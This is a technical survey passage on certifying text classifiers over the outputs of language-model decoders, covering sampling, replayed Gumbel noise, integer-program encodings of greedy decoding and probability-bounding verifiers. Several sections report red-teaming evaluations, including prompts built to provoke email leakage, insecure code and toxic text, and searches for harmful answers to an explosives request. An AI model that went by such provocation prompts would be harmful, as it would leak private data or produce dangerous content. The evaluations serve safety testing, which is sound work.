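Chatbots often sample each token from probabilities computed by softmax. Softmax gives token *i* the probability *e*<sup>ℓᵢ</sup>/*S*, where ℓᵢ is the token's logit and *S* is the sum of *e*<sup>ℓ</sup> over the whole vocabulary. This probability is positive for every token, so, as Welleck and colleagues observe, every finite sequence has a positive probability, whatever the model's input.

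In the example at *z* = 0.5, "good" and "fine" have a logit of 0.5 and "poor" has 0.45. Greedy decoding never writes "poor", but sampling writes it 32% of the time. Many systems divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature of 0.01 reduces the probability of "poor" to 0.3%, but no positive temperature reduces it to zero in exact arithmetic.

The claim "the classifier is right on every possible output" now hardly depends on *Z*, because every *z* can produce every string. It is true only if the classifier returns *y* on all strings, or on all strings up to the cap if length is capped, and such a classifier is useless. A verifier that reports the claim as false is correct, but the counterexample might have a probability of 10<sup>−30</sup>. A useful certificate has to make a different claim, and there are three main options.

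### Fixing the random noise

The Gumbel-max identity separates the decoder's computation from its randomness. For each token *i*, the decoder draws an independent number *U*ᵢ from the Gumbel distribution, so that *U*ᵢ is below *x* with probability exp(−*e*<sup>−*x*</sup>). It then chooses the token with the largest ℓᵢ + *U*ᵢ, which selects each token with exactly its softmax probability.

In the proof, the noisy logit of token *i* has density *e*<sup>ℓᵢ − *x*</sup> exp(−*e*<sup>ℓᵢ − *x*</sup>) at *x*, and the noisy logit of another token *j* falls below *x* with probability exp(−*e*<sup>ℓⱼ − *x*</sup>). Multiplying the density by these probabilities for all the other tokens gives *e*<sup>ℓᵢ</sup> *e*<sup>−*x*</sup> exp(−*S e*<sup>−*x*</sup>). The integral over all *x* is *e*<sup>ℓᵢ</sup>/*S*, the softmax probability.

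*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) applies this at every step of a language model. Once the noise is fixed, the input determines the whole text. Sampling with fixed noise is greedy decoding with a known constant added to each logit, so a verifier can use all the methods for greedy decoding.

Suppose the noise for "good", "fine" and "poor" is 1.1, −0.2 and 0.4. The noisy logit of "good" is at least 1.5 throughout the region, while that of "fine" is at most 0.4 and that of "poor" is 0.85, so the decoder always writes "good" and the jump at *z* = 0.5 disappears. If the noise is instead 0.3, −0.5 and 0.4, the decoder writes "poor" whenever *z* is below 0.55, so a certificate for the first set of noise values doesn't cover the second.

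The certificate is therefore useful only if the deployed system uses the same noise, which for 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 is a million numbers per sentence. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, avoid storing these numbers by saving the state of the random number generator at each step and recreating the noise from it. They use this to show how a story would have continued if one of its words had been different. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) replays noise in a similar way to generate versions of a student's writing for a different target score.

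A proof for the Gumbel-max sampler does not cover a deployed system that samples by another method, even with the same seed. Such a system might, for example, draw one number between 0 and 1 and go down the list of tokens until their total probability exceeds it. Ravfogel and colleagues stress that two samplers can have identical probabilities and still respond differently when the logits change.

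Certifying many separate draws of the noise leads to a statistical guarantee and is more practical than treating the noise as an extra input and certifying a whole box of noise values. To contain all 50,000 values for a single step with 99% probability, the box would have to run from about −2.8 to 16.1. The verifier would then have to keep every token whose logit is within about 19 of the largest, which could be much of the vocabulary.

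### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

Top-*k* sampling considers only the *k* most probable tokens at each step. Top-*p* (nucleus) sampling considers the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds *p*. Both give every other token a probability of exactly zero, so a claim about every possible output can be true again.

The verifier needs a slightly different rule for finding candidates. For top-*k*, let *L*ₖ be the *k*-th largest of the lower bounds on the logits. A token whose upper bound is below *L*ₖ ranks below at least *k* others at every *z*, so the verifier can discard it. For top-*p*, the verifier can discard a token if the tokens certain to rank above it have a total probability certain to exceed *p*.

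Top-*k* and top-*p* sampling add new jumps. With *k* = 2, the decoder in the example chooses between "good" and "fine" when *z* is between 0.45 and 0.55. Just below 0.45, "poor" overtakes "good" and enters the top two, so its probability jumps from 0 to about 47%. The same happens just above 0.55, where "poor" overtakes "fine". A claim about every possible output therefore has to cover "poor". With plain Gumbel-max sampling, replaying the same noise after the logits change replaces a token only if some other token has become more likely relative to it. Chatzi and colleagues note that restricting the choice to the top *k* or top *p* removes this guarantee, because a token can drop out of the set.

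Sampling also makes branching worse. With *k* = 50, a single latent vector can produce up to 50<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>34</sup>, sequences of 20 tokens. Shrinking *Z* to one point would still leave all of these sequences possible, whereas greedy decoding would then produce only one, because its output varies only with *z*.

Like greedy decoding, both methods can exclude the end token forever. Welleck and colleagues prevent this by always including it in the set of tokens to sample from. The decoder then stops with probability 1 whenever plain sampling does. However, every beginning of a sentence also becomes a possible output, so the classifier must correctly label fragments such as "The film was".

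### Bounding the chance of an error

The remaining option accepts that errors are possible and limits how often they occur. The claim is that, for every *z* in *Z*,

the probability that *f*(*G*(*z*)) ≠ *y* is at most δ.

The probability is taken only over the decoder's random choices, not over *Z*. An average over *Z* could be low even if the error rate were high in a small part of the region.

For the one-word reviews, let *y* be "positive", and suppose the classifier returns it for "good" and "fine" but not for "poor". The error probability at *z* is then

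*e*<sup>0.45</sup>/(*e*<sup>0.45</sup> + *e*<sup>*z*</sup> + *e*<sup>1 − *z*</sup>).

It is largest at *z* = 0.5, where it equals 0.322. Interval bounds allow "good" and "fine" to have logits of 0.4 at the same time, which gives a slightly loose but still informative upper limit of 0.345. Splitting the region tightens the limit.

Plain sampling has an advantage over greedy decoding here because its probabilities change smoothly as *z* moves, even at the ties where the greedy output jumps. The probabilities are therefore nearly constant across a small piece of *Z*. The classifier also receives only real sentences, not points between words.

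Long sentences are harder because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small errors in the bounds multiply. The bound of 0.345 is 7% too high, and the same relative error at each of 20 steps would make the bound on the whole sentence almost four times the true value. There are also too many sentences to add up one by one. Wadhwa and colleagues compute sound bounds on such a sum for one fixed prompt, but a latent region requires bounds that hold for every *z* in it.

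The choice of δ depends on who can use the system and how often. At δ = 0.001, a million conversations could include a thousand errors. Someone who finds the worst *z* and can try it 1,000 times has up to a 63% chance of seeing at least one error.

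## Encoding greedy decoding exactly as an integer program

Merging "good" and "fine" into one region made it seem that the decoder could write "until", but following every branch separately can mean checking billions of sentences. An integer program avoids the false merging without listing the sentences in advance. It describes the decoder with linear equations and inequalities, some of whose variables must be 0 or 1, and a solver looks for values that satisfy all of them. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Wang, Bunel and colleagues (2019) used such a program to verify a small image-captioning network, including the loop that feeds each chosen token back. They describe their method as the first formal verification of recurrent models with variable-length outputs.

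### A proof that the output stops in time

The property they verified is that greedy decoding produces the end token within *K* steps for every input *x* in a set *S*. A system without this property can waste a lot of computation or pass another program a text too long for it to handle.

An input breaks the property if some other token has a larger logit than the end token at each of the first *K* steps. The lead at each step is the largest logit of any other token minus the logit of the end token. The program maximises the smallest of the *K* leads over all inputs in *S*. If the maximum is negative, the end token has the largest logit at some step for every input, so the property holds. If it is positive, the solver returns an input that breaks the property.

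To find the maximum, the solver first lets every binary variable take any value between 0 and 1. This leaves a linear program whose optimum is at least as high as the true maximum. If that optimum is negative, the proof is finished. Otherwise the solver picks a binary variable, sets it to 0 in one subproblem and to 1 in another, and repeats the process on each. This is branch and bound again, applied to the program's variables instead of the latent region.

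### ReLUs, tokens and feedback as constraints

Affine layers are already linear equations. A ReLU needs one binary variable, δ, and a lower and an upper bound on its input. Suppose the input *x* lies between −1 and 2. The output *y* then has to satisfy

*y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *x*, *y* ≤ 2δ, *y* ≤ *x* + (1 − δ).

When δ = 0, the first and third constraints force *y* to be 0, and the second allows this only if *x* is at most 0. When δ = 1, the second and fourth force *y* to equal *x*, and the first requires *x* to be at least 0. The two cases reproduce the ReLU exactly. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes an older variant that uses the larger of the two bounds, here 2, in both places. This variant is also exact but gives the solver a looser starting point.

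The new part of the encoding is argmax. Each token *i* gets a binary variable δᵢ, and exactly one of these variables must be 1. Such a list of variables is called one-hot. If *o*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, *l*ᵢ its lower bound, *u* the highest upper bound of any logit and *m* the largest logit, the constraints are

For every token *i*, *m* ≥ *o*ᵢ and *m* ≤ *o*ᵢ + (*u* − *l*ᵢ)(1 − δᵢ), and the δᵢ sum to 1.

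Setting δᵢ to 1 reduces the second constraint to *m* ≤ *o*ᵢ, so token *i* must have the largest logit. Setting it to 0 loosens the constraint so much that it always holds. When two tokens tie, either may be selected, so a proof covers every way of breaking ties.

The input to the next step is the sum of δᵢ*e*ᵢ over all tokens, where *e*ᵢ is the embedding of token *i*. Because only one δᵢ is 1, the sum equals that token's embedding, and it is linear in the variables. The program then repeats the constraints of the decoding step, with new variables, for each further token. The bounds for the next step come from the bounds on the hidden state and the smallest and largest values of each coordinate across all token embeddings.

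In the film review, *z* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the logits of "good", "fine" and "poor" are *z*, 1 − *z* and 0.45. Setting the variable for "poor" to 1 requires *m* ≤ 0.45. But *m* is at least *z* and at least 1 − *z*, so *z* would have to be at most 0.45 and at least 0.55, which is impossible. The program therefore excludes "poor", and the remaining inputs to the second step are (1, 0) and (0, 1). In both cases, another token has a logit of 1, which is higher than the 0.6 of "until", so the program excludes "until" as well.

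The solver has to branch to reach this result. At *z* = 0.5, the relaxed program allows the variable for "poor" to be as high as 2/3. It also allows "good" and "fine" a half each, so the second step can receive the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) and select "until". Branching on "good" and then on "poor" leaves only embeddings of actual tokens. Bounds over a convex region cannot replace this split by token, but the solver performs it only where the proof requires it.

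### Proofs for captions of handwritten digits

Wang and colleagues tested the verifier on Multi-MNIST, a set of images each showing one to three handwritten digits side by side. The caption lists the digits from left to right. The network has a four-layer image encoder and a recurrent ReLU decoder with a 32-dimensional hidden state and 32-dimensional token embeddings. It reached 91.2% accuracy on the test set.

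For each image, the team tried to prove that no small change to the pixels could make the caption longer than the true one. They used the integer programming solver SCIP, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. SCIP found proofs at small radii, but it ran out of time more often as the radius grew, and a large share of the images remained undecided.

Attacks on the same network gave consistent results. On images with pixel values between −1 and 1, projected gradient descent did not lengthen any captions in 10,000 steps at radii up to 0.01. At a radius of 0.1, one attack changed the caption "6, 1" to "6, 1, 1".

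This text decoder is very small. Its vocabulary presumably consists of ten digits and an end token, so four steps need only 44 binary variables for argmax. The image encoder's ReLUs probably caused much of the difficulty. A certificate for generated text does not need that encoder, because the latent region enters the decoder directly, but it must include the text classifier.

Attack results on a larger captioning model, Show-and-Tell, were one reason for building the verifier. Attacks on 500 images, at a radius of 0.5, produced only one caption of more than 20 words. That could mean the model is robust or the attack is weak, and a verifier could in principle determine which. However, the team reports verification results only for the digit captions. Show-and-Tell's decoder is an LSTM, a recurrent network that contains sigmoids and products of variables, which these linear constraints cannot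 represent exactly.

### Attacks on tokens and on embeddings

A separate experiment shows how much the restriction to real tokens can matter. Wang and colleagues attacked a German-to-English translation model to try to make its output as long as possible. When the attack could replace every input token with any other token, about 10% of the attacks produced more than 100 tokens. In the most extreme case, a three-token input produced a 575-token output. Many of the long outputs ended by repeating one or a few words. Replacing the tokens at random produced more than 100 tokens only three times in a million.

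In a second version, the attack could move the input embeddings to any vectors, including ones that belong to no token. Every attack then produced more than 500 tokens.

A verifier that treats the embeddings as an unrestricted continuous region would have to report all of these failures, even if no user could type the inputs that cause them. The integer program's one-hot variables exclude such inputs. The experiment does not show how often these failures occur in a small region, because the embedding attack had no distance limit. It also does not show that 90% of the sentences have no replacement that gives a long output, because searching over tokens is harder than moving freely through a continuous space and may have missed some.

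### Asking for a misclassified sentence

The same program can verify a text classifier over a latent region. The generator has to decode greedily from a latent vector, as the recurrent decoder in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015) does in one of the paper's evaluations. It also has to consist of piecewise-linear layers, so an LSTM decoder would need replacing with a ReLU network. The program then takes four steps to build:

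1. Replace the image with the latent vector *z* and constrain *z* to *Z*. A box needs two inequalities per coordinate. A segment needs a single variable α between 0 and 1, with *z* = *e*₁ + α(*e*₂ − *e*₁).
2. Write out the decoder for each token, with one-hot variables for the winner.
3. Multiply the same one-hot variables by the classifier's own token embeddings, and encode the classifier's layers.
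4. Minimise the margin of the correct label *y* over a wrong one. With more than two labels, solve the program once for each wrong label.

If the smallest margin is positive, the classifier is right on every sentence that the decoder produces from *Z*, so the solver can stop as soon as its lower bound on the margin rises above zero. If the smallest margin is zero or negative, the solver returns a latent vector and a sentence, and running the real decoder and classifier on that vector confirms or rejects the counterexample.

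A ball is not a polytope, so it needs a quadratic constraint or a box around it. Any conversion between the decoder's tokens and the classifier's tokens requires its own constraints.

Sentences of different lengths are easiest to handle in separate programs. With a cap of 20 tokens, including the end token, the end token can appear at any of 20 positions or not at all, which gives 21 programs. The program for a given position sets the end token's variable to 1 at that position and to 0 at all earlier ones, and the program with no end token sets it to 0 everywhere. Each program then applies the classifier to an input of known length.

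If the classifier is too complicated to encode, the solver can list the decoder's sentences instead. After it finds "good fun", an extra constraint excludes that sentence by requiring the variables for "good" at step 1 and "fun" at step 2 to sum to at most 1. The next run finds "fine overall". Once that is also excluded, the program has no solution, so the list is complete, and running the classifier on both sentences finishes the proof. This works for any classifier, but it needs one solver run per sentence, plus one to show that none remain.

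To allow for rounding in the deployed decoder, the verifier adds 2η to the right-hand side of the second argmax constraint, where η is again the largest possible error in a logit.

The solver makes rounding errors of its own. It accepts a binary variable that differs slightly from 0 or 1, which can create false counterexamples, but we can detect these by running the real networks. A more serious error would make the solver discard a subproblem that contains a real counterexample. A strict proof therefore requires the solver to use exact arithmetic or write a log that an independent program can check.

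### A million variables before any layer

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 steps, encoding the argmax takes 50,000 × 20 = 1,000,000 binary variables. The ReLUs in the unrolled decoder and the classifier require additional binary variables.

Storing the integer program is also a problem. If embeddings and hidden states have 1,024 coordinates, encoding one embedding lookup takes 50,000 × 1,024, or about 51 million, coefficients, and computing the logits takes as many again. Over 20 steps this comes to about 2 billion coefficients. Before the solver starts, they already take up roughly 25 gigabytes at 12 bytes each.

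Only one of the 50,000 variables at each step can be 1, so 20 steps allow 50,000<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>94</sup>, combinations instead of 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>. That is still far too many to check one by one, so the method depends on removing most of the variables in advance.

Work on image classifiers shows that this is possible. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. Their bounds proved that a large fraction of the ReLUs were always active or always inactive over the region, so those units needed no binary variable. On one classifier of handwritten digits, the solver took an average of 0.08 seconds per image once it had the bounds. With bounds computed over all possible images instead of the small region around each one, the average rose to 56 seconds. For text,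 this suggests computing every bound over *Z* itself, and dividing *Z* into smaller pieces if the bounds remain loose.

### Removing tokens and adding cuts

Tokens that the bounds exclude need no variables. If ten tokens remain at each of 20 steps, encoding argmax takes 200 binary variables instead of a million. Tjeng and colleagues use almost the same rule for the maximum of several numbers, but they also drop a number whose upper bound equals the largest lower bound. That is safe when only the value of the maximum matters, but not for text, because the decoder could choose the dropped token in a tie.

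A linear program like the one Grivas and colleagues used can rule out "poor" before the solver starts, which bounds on single logits cannot do. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that finds the greatest amount by which one linear function can exceed all the others. For "poor" this maximum is −0.05, at *z* = 0.5, so "poor" never has the highest logit and its variable can be removed.

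The program can also grow one step at a time. After encoding the first step, the solver checks each remaining token and drops those that no *z* can produce. It then computes bounds for the second step from the embeddings of the tokens that are left. This takes many extra solver runs, but on shorter programs, and each token removed early narrows the bounds at every later step.

The verifier can also remove ReLUs whose input depends on a single token. Such a unit has only one possible output for each token, so the verifier can calculate these outputs beforehand and replace the unit with their sum, each multiplied by the token's one-hot variable. Earlier, a classifier with the score |*x*₁ − *x*₂| − 0.5 passed both "good" and "fine" but failed at their midpoint. Its score is 0.5 for either word, so the replacement is 0.5 times the variable for "good" plus 0.5 times the variable for "fine". With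 "poor" gone, the two variables add up to 1, so the score is 0.5 even in the relaxed program, which removes the false counterexample without branching. In a classifier for longer texts, this works for the layers that process each token separately.

For the other ReLUs, extra inequalities called cuts can tighten the relaxed program. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a ReLU applied to *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1.5, with both inputs between 0 and 1. At (1, 0) the sum is −0.5 and the true output is 0, but the usual relaxation allows 0.25. The cut *y* ≤ 0.5*x*₂ excludes that false value without excluding any true output. On classifiers of handwritten digits, such cuts reduced solving times by orders of magnitude. The paper also derives cuts for ReLUs with some one-hot inputs. These suit a decoding step that combines a token with a continuous hidden state.

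Removing the feedback would simplify the program much more, since every step's logits would depend only on *z*. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* tried a decoder that received none of the previous words, but the decoder's samples were no longer plausible English sentences.

### Transformers and later work

Most current text generators are transformers, which are harder to encode than ReLU networks. Their attention layers multiply variables together and apply softmax, which is not piecewise linear. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) obtains an exact encoding by replacing softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise-linear function that also turns scores into weights that add up to 1. It also simplifies layer normalisation and keeps quadratic constraints for the products.

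Their network predicts when a car will leave its lane. It has about 1,600 neurons and takes a sequence of ten time steps as input, and the region changes only the last step. The program had about 2,500 binary variables. In a test on five inputs, using better bounds and gradually enlarging the search region reduced the average solving time from 2,367 to 223 seconds, though some inputs in a later comparison still took more than an hour. Sparsemax reduced accuracy only slightly on this task, but an existing chatbot would need retraining before anyone could encode it this way.

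The closest later technique for feedback comes from control. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) verifies recurrent networks that repeatedly act on an environment and observe the result. Their program adds constraints step by step, and they use bounds to remove binary variables for ReLUs that cannot switch. Their method was faster than the previous best on every problem they compared, sometimes by a factor of ten.

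One of their examples shows why an exact encoding is useful over many steps. A small recurrent network always outputs 0, but interval bounds allow its output to grow by 1 at each step, reaching 3 after three steps. The bounds alone therefore cannot prove that the output stays below 2, but the integer program can.

*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) avoids copying the network for every step. It looks for limits on the hidden values that grow in proportion to time, such as "at most 0.3 times the number of steps", and solves a separate integer program for each layer. Solving these programs was never the slowest part of its experiments. But limits on the hidden state don't record which tokens occur together, so for text they would be more useful for computing bounds than for replacing the one-hot variables.

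Even incomplete methods can need a lot of time or memory on long sequences. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested several such methods on gated recurrent models. With CROWN, which uses linear bounds, the time to compute each bound grew roughly with the square of the distance over which it tracked a changed token, for distances from 16 to 64 positions. α-CROWN, a tighter version, exceeded its memory limit at 16 positions.

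Other researchers verify generated text without an integer program. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) starts from a given string and follows only the most probable tokens at each step. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) takes a GPT-2 model that plans manufacturing operations and represents it as a Markov chain, a system of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Both start from discrete text, whereas the claim here covers a continuous region of latent vectors. Ghitu and Wicker certify generated text, but against changes to the training data.

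Searches up to December 2026 found no work that extends Wang and colleagues' encoding to a text classifier, or that verifies one through an autoregressive decoder by any other method. The adaptation described above is therefore untested. A reasonable first trial would use a ReLU decoder with a few hundred words, sentences of about five tokens and a short latent segment. ExactLine can compute the correct answer on such a segment, so comparing results would reveal any mistakes in the encoding before it is used on a box.

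## Bounding probabilities over the tree of possible outputs

An integer program covers greedy decoding, but a certificate for a decoder that samples its tokens must bound the probability of an error. For a single prompt or latent vector, a verifier can do this by running the decoder on the most likely beginnings of sentences and tracking how much probability it has not yet examined. This method needs no bounds on the decoder's layers, so it works on ordinary language models with tens of billions of parameters.

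### Two bounds from an unfinished tree

BEAVER, the verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, stores the texts it has explored in a prefix tree. The root is the empty text, and each branch adds one token. A node's probability is the product of the token probabilities on the path to it. Some leaves are finished texts, which end with the end token or reach the length cap, and the others are unfinished texts that the model would continue. The leaf probabilities always add up to 1, because expanding a leaf divides its probability among its children.

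The user supplies a model, a prompt, a checker that passes or fails any finished text, and a tolerance ε. In the current version of the paper, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the root as the only unresolved leaf, with probability 1.
2. Pick the unresolved leaf with the highest probability.
3. If the text is unfinished, run the model on it once. This gives the probability of every possible next token, and each extended text becomes a new unresolved leaf.
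4. If the text is finished, run the checker and record the leaf as passing or failing.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no unresolved leaf has a probability above ε, or until the budget runs out.

The total probability of the passing leaves is a lower bound on the probability that the model's output passes. The upper bound is 1 minus the total for the failing leaves, which counts all the unresolved probability as passing. Both bounds hold after every step, so the user can stop at any time.

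Suppose a decoder continues "The film was …" with "good", "fine" or "poor", with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. An output counts as correct if the classifier labels it positive, and the tolerance is 0.08.

| Leaf picked | Probability | Result | Bounds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The empty text | 1 | "good" 0.7, "fine" 0.2, "poor" 0.1 | 0 to 1 |
| "good" | 0.7 | finished 0.63, "good until" 0.07 | 0 to 1 |
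| "good", finished | 0.63 | correct | 0.63 to 1 |
| "fine" | 0.2 | "fine overall" 0.08, "fine until" 0.07, "fine but" 0.05 | 0.63 to 1 |
| "poor" | 0.1 | finished 0.10 | 0.63 to 1 |
| "poor", finished | 0.10 | wrong | 0.63 to 0.90 |

After four runs of the model, the probability of a correct output lies between 0.63 and 0.90. The gap of 0.27 is the total probability of the four unfinished texts. If the application requires a probability of at least 0.95, these bounds prove that the system fails. If it requires 0.6, the system passes. If it requires 0.8, the verifier has to continue with a smaller tolerance.

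Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier that expands one text per run can reach the tolerance in fewer runs than one that always picks the likeliest leaf. Any such verifier has to expand every unfinished text with a probability above ε. A text is never more probable than its beginning, so picking the likeliest leaf expands all of these texts and no others. The example has four such texts, including the empty text.

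The theorem concerns the tolerance, not the gap between the bounds. If a leaf with probability 0.20 splits into thousands of tiny pieces and one with probability 0.19 ends at the next token, expanding the less likely leaf first would narrow the gap faster, but the verifier can't know this in advance. In the team's experiments, the verifier also reached its final verdicts in fewer runs when it picked the likeliest leaf than when it used either of the two alternatives they tried.

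### A text classifier as the checker

The checker can be any program that always gives the same result on the same text. To certify a classifier *f* at a latent vector *z* with correct label *y*, the verifier uses a checker that passes a text when *f* returns *y*. The two bounds then enclose the probability that *f*(*G*(*z*)) = *y*. The classifier can have any architecture, because the verifier only runs it on real sentences. It can also use its own tokenizer, because the verifier can convert each leaf to plain text first.

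In one experiment, Wadhwa and colleagues use Detoxify, a classifier of toxic language, to decide whether a language model's response is acceptable. They certify the language model and assume that Detoxify's labels are correct. Certifying a classifier requires a separate source of correct labels. Usually the label comes from the latent vector, on the assumption that everything the decoder writes from that vector has the same meaning. Sampling makes this assumption less reliable, because an unlikely continuation under a positive label, such as "good until the last hour ruined it", may be negative. The checker would then count the classifier's correct answer as an error.

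Some checkers can decide a case before the text is finished. In the toxicity experiment, a response fails if Detoxify gives any prefix of it a score of at least 0.5. No continuation can undo that failure, so BEAVER records the whole branch as failing without exploring it. An ordinary label can't be decided early in this way because later words can change it, as when "The film was poor" continues "at first but wonderful by the end".

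### Results on five language models

The experiments test whether five models with downloadable weights, from 4 to 70 billion parameters, leak email addresses from a public collection of Enron's emails, complete C or C++ code insecurely, or continue a sentence in a toxic way. Each of these three tasks has 300 prompts, which combine a request with instructions designed to provoke a violation. Responses are at most 16 tokens long for the email task and 32 for the others. A prompt counts as risky if the response has more than a 10% chance of being a violation.

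The team compared BEAVER with a verifier they built that samples whole responses and adds the exact probability of each new one to the passing or failing total, which also gives sound bounds. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 969 of the 1,500 model-prompt pairs as risky, 7.6 times as many as sampling, with less than a quarter as many model runs. On insecure code, it certified 1.2 times as many as sampling. On email addresses, the two methods reached nearly the same verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many runs because it kept drawing the same few likely addresses.

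Checking responses before they were finished probably explains much of BEAVER's advantage over sampling on toxicity. The sampling verifier checked only whole responses, so it could subtract the probability of only one toxic response at a time, while BEAVER removed everything that followed a toxic beginning. The order of the search mattered much less. For the model Gemma-3-12B, a variant of BEAVER that picked leaves at random, in proportion to their probability, certified 283 prompts as risky, compared with 281 for the standard version and 52 for sampling. If a classifier's label can change until the last word, BEAVER's advantage may be closer to its advantage on email addresses, where it also checked only finished responses.

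BEAVER is better at exposing frequent errors than at proving that errors are rare. To prove an error rate of at most 0.1%, the verifier has to resolve at least 99.9% of the probability. With the model Qwen3-4B on the code task, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the average number of runs from 219 to 6,126, but the average gap fell only from 0.39 to 0.15. BEAVER also saves memory by keeping at most 500 tokens, or 99% of the probability, at each expansion. It counts the rest as permanently unresolved, which keeps the bounds sound. On toxicity and code, this discarded part averaged about 2%, which is far too much to prove an error rate of at most 0.1%.

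These figures are for sampling at temperature 1. More selective sampling concentrates the probability on fewer texts. With a temperature of 0.7, top-*k* of 20 and top-*p* of 0.8, the number of undecided code prompts for Qwen3-4B fell from 144 to 9, and the average gap fell to 0.011. Greedy decoding follows only one path, so no prompt remained undecided. The verifier should therefore use the deployed system's decoding settings.

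Verifying a prompt took about two minutes on the toxicity and code tasks. On the toxicity task, running Detoxify on every node took 73% of that time, so a slow classifier can take more time than the language model. The number of texts above the tolerance also grows with their length. For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the team sampled the reasoning and bounded only the 32-token answer after each sample.

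The algorithm is deterministic, but repeating a run with the same settings changed the verdict on 3 to 6 of 300 prompts because the server returned slightly different token probabilities each time. A bound close to the required threshold therefore needs a margin for rounding error.

### Markov chains of likely tokens

A tree of texts is also a Markov chain, with texts as states and token probabilities as transitions, so existing software for checking Markov chains can analyse it. LLMCHECKER, a tool that Gross and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds a reduced chain. At each step it keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches *k*. It assigns the remaining probability to a terminal state and doesn't explore the other tokens. The program Storm then computes the probability of reaching a state with a given property.

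A sentiment classifier can define the property. Starting from "The exam was", with α = 0.9, *k* = 5 and four further tokens, Gemma-7B reached a clearly positive text with probability 0.10 and a clearly negative one with probability 0.0003. These are the probabilities that the text has the property at some step, so "The exam was good" would count even if the next words reversed it. A claim about the finished text needs an extra condition on the step number.

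Each result is exact for the reduced chain but only a lower bound for the language model. In an experiment on gender bias, α was 0.8 and the texts had five further tokens, so the chain could omit up to 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> = 67% of the probability even if the limit of *k* tokens never applied. A result of zero therefore doesn't show that the model never produces the text in question. The chain can also become large; for Mistral-7B, it had 255,085 states and took more than 13 hours to build and check.

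*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, a September 2026 study by the same research group, uses the omitted probability to compute an upper bound. Its method sends unlikely tokens and paths to one terminal state, and texts that reach the depth limit to another. The true probability of a property lies between the chain's result and that result plus the probability of reaching either terminal state. BEAVER uses the same reasoning for its bounds, but it expands the most likely leaf at each step, while this method expands the tree level by level and discards whatever falls below fixed thresholds.

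The version of the study's GPT-2 manufacturing planner trained on 15% of the data got every test example right with greedy decoding, but over 9% of its probability went to outputs that greedy decoding never selects. Those outputs were not examined and may or may not be valid plans, so the chain only bounds the average probability of a valid plan between 0.907 and 1. Lowering the thresholds reduces the unexamined probability only up to a point. For the version trained on 70% of the data, about 1.9% remained unexamined even at very low thresholds, because it was spread over many individually unlikely plans.

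The same study used an external chemistry program to check the output of a model that writes molecules as strings of characters. For the 90 prompts with at least one valid result, about two thirds of the probability of finished strings belonged to strings that the program judged to be impossible molecules. The team added this checker without changing how they built the chain, and a text classifier could replace it in the same way.

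### Lower bounds on rare failures

A verifier that only needs to show that a system fails can skip the passing outputs. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, add up the probabilities of the harmful responses they find. The total is a valid lower bound on the probability of harm even if the heuristic guiding the search is unreliable. Their heuristic averages the model's internal activations over 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses, then favours likely texts whose activations point in the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one.

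In one test, using a budget of 1,000 tokens, the method proved that Llama 3.2 3B had at least a 4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> probability of responding harmfully to a request for the ingredients of an explosive. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful response. For a text classifier, such a result would disprove a claimed error rate of one in ten million, but it could not prove a claimed rate because it sets no upper limit on the errors that the search missed.

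Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented Nazeri and colleagues' method and ran it with the same budget as BEAVER on 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B. It certified 20 of the prompts as risky, while BEAVER certified 47. But Nazeri and colleagues designed their method for failures far rarer than the 10% threshold used in this test.

Lower bounds can be close to the true value when a few texts account for most of the relevant probability. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measure how likely a model is to reproduce a passage from its training data with a few changes. Their method uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable texts at each length, and adds up the probabilities of the final texts that closely match the passage. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, this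 took about as much computation as drawing 20 samples and gave a lower bound of about 0.01, 89% of an estimate from 10,000 samples.

When a model's predictions are less certain, the same approach can miss most of the probability. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter and colleagues, 2022) used beam search to estimate the probability of events several tokens ahead. For GPT-2 and events four tokens ahead, the median error was 82% of the true probability. Importance sampling, which draws texts that fit the event and corrects for having favoured them, had a median error of 13%, but it gives an estimate rather than a sound bound. Longer texts and higher temperatures made beam search worse because they spread the probability over more sequences. Certifying a classifier runs into the same problem if the classifier's errors are scattered over thousands of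 unlikely sentences.

### From one latent point to a region

All of these methods fix one prompt or latent vector. Their bounds don't carry over to a neighbouring vector because it gives every token a slightly different probability. Wadhwa and colleagues extend their results by verifying a random sample of prompts, which supports a statistical claim about the share of prompts that are risky but not a claim about every prompt.

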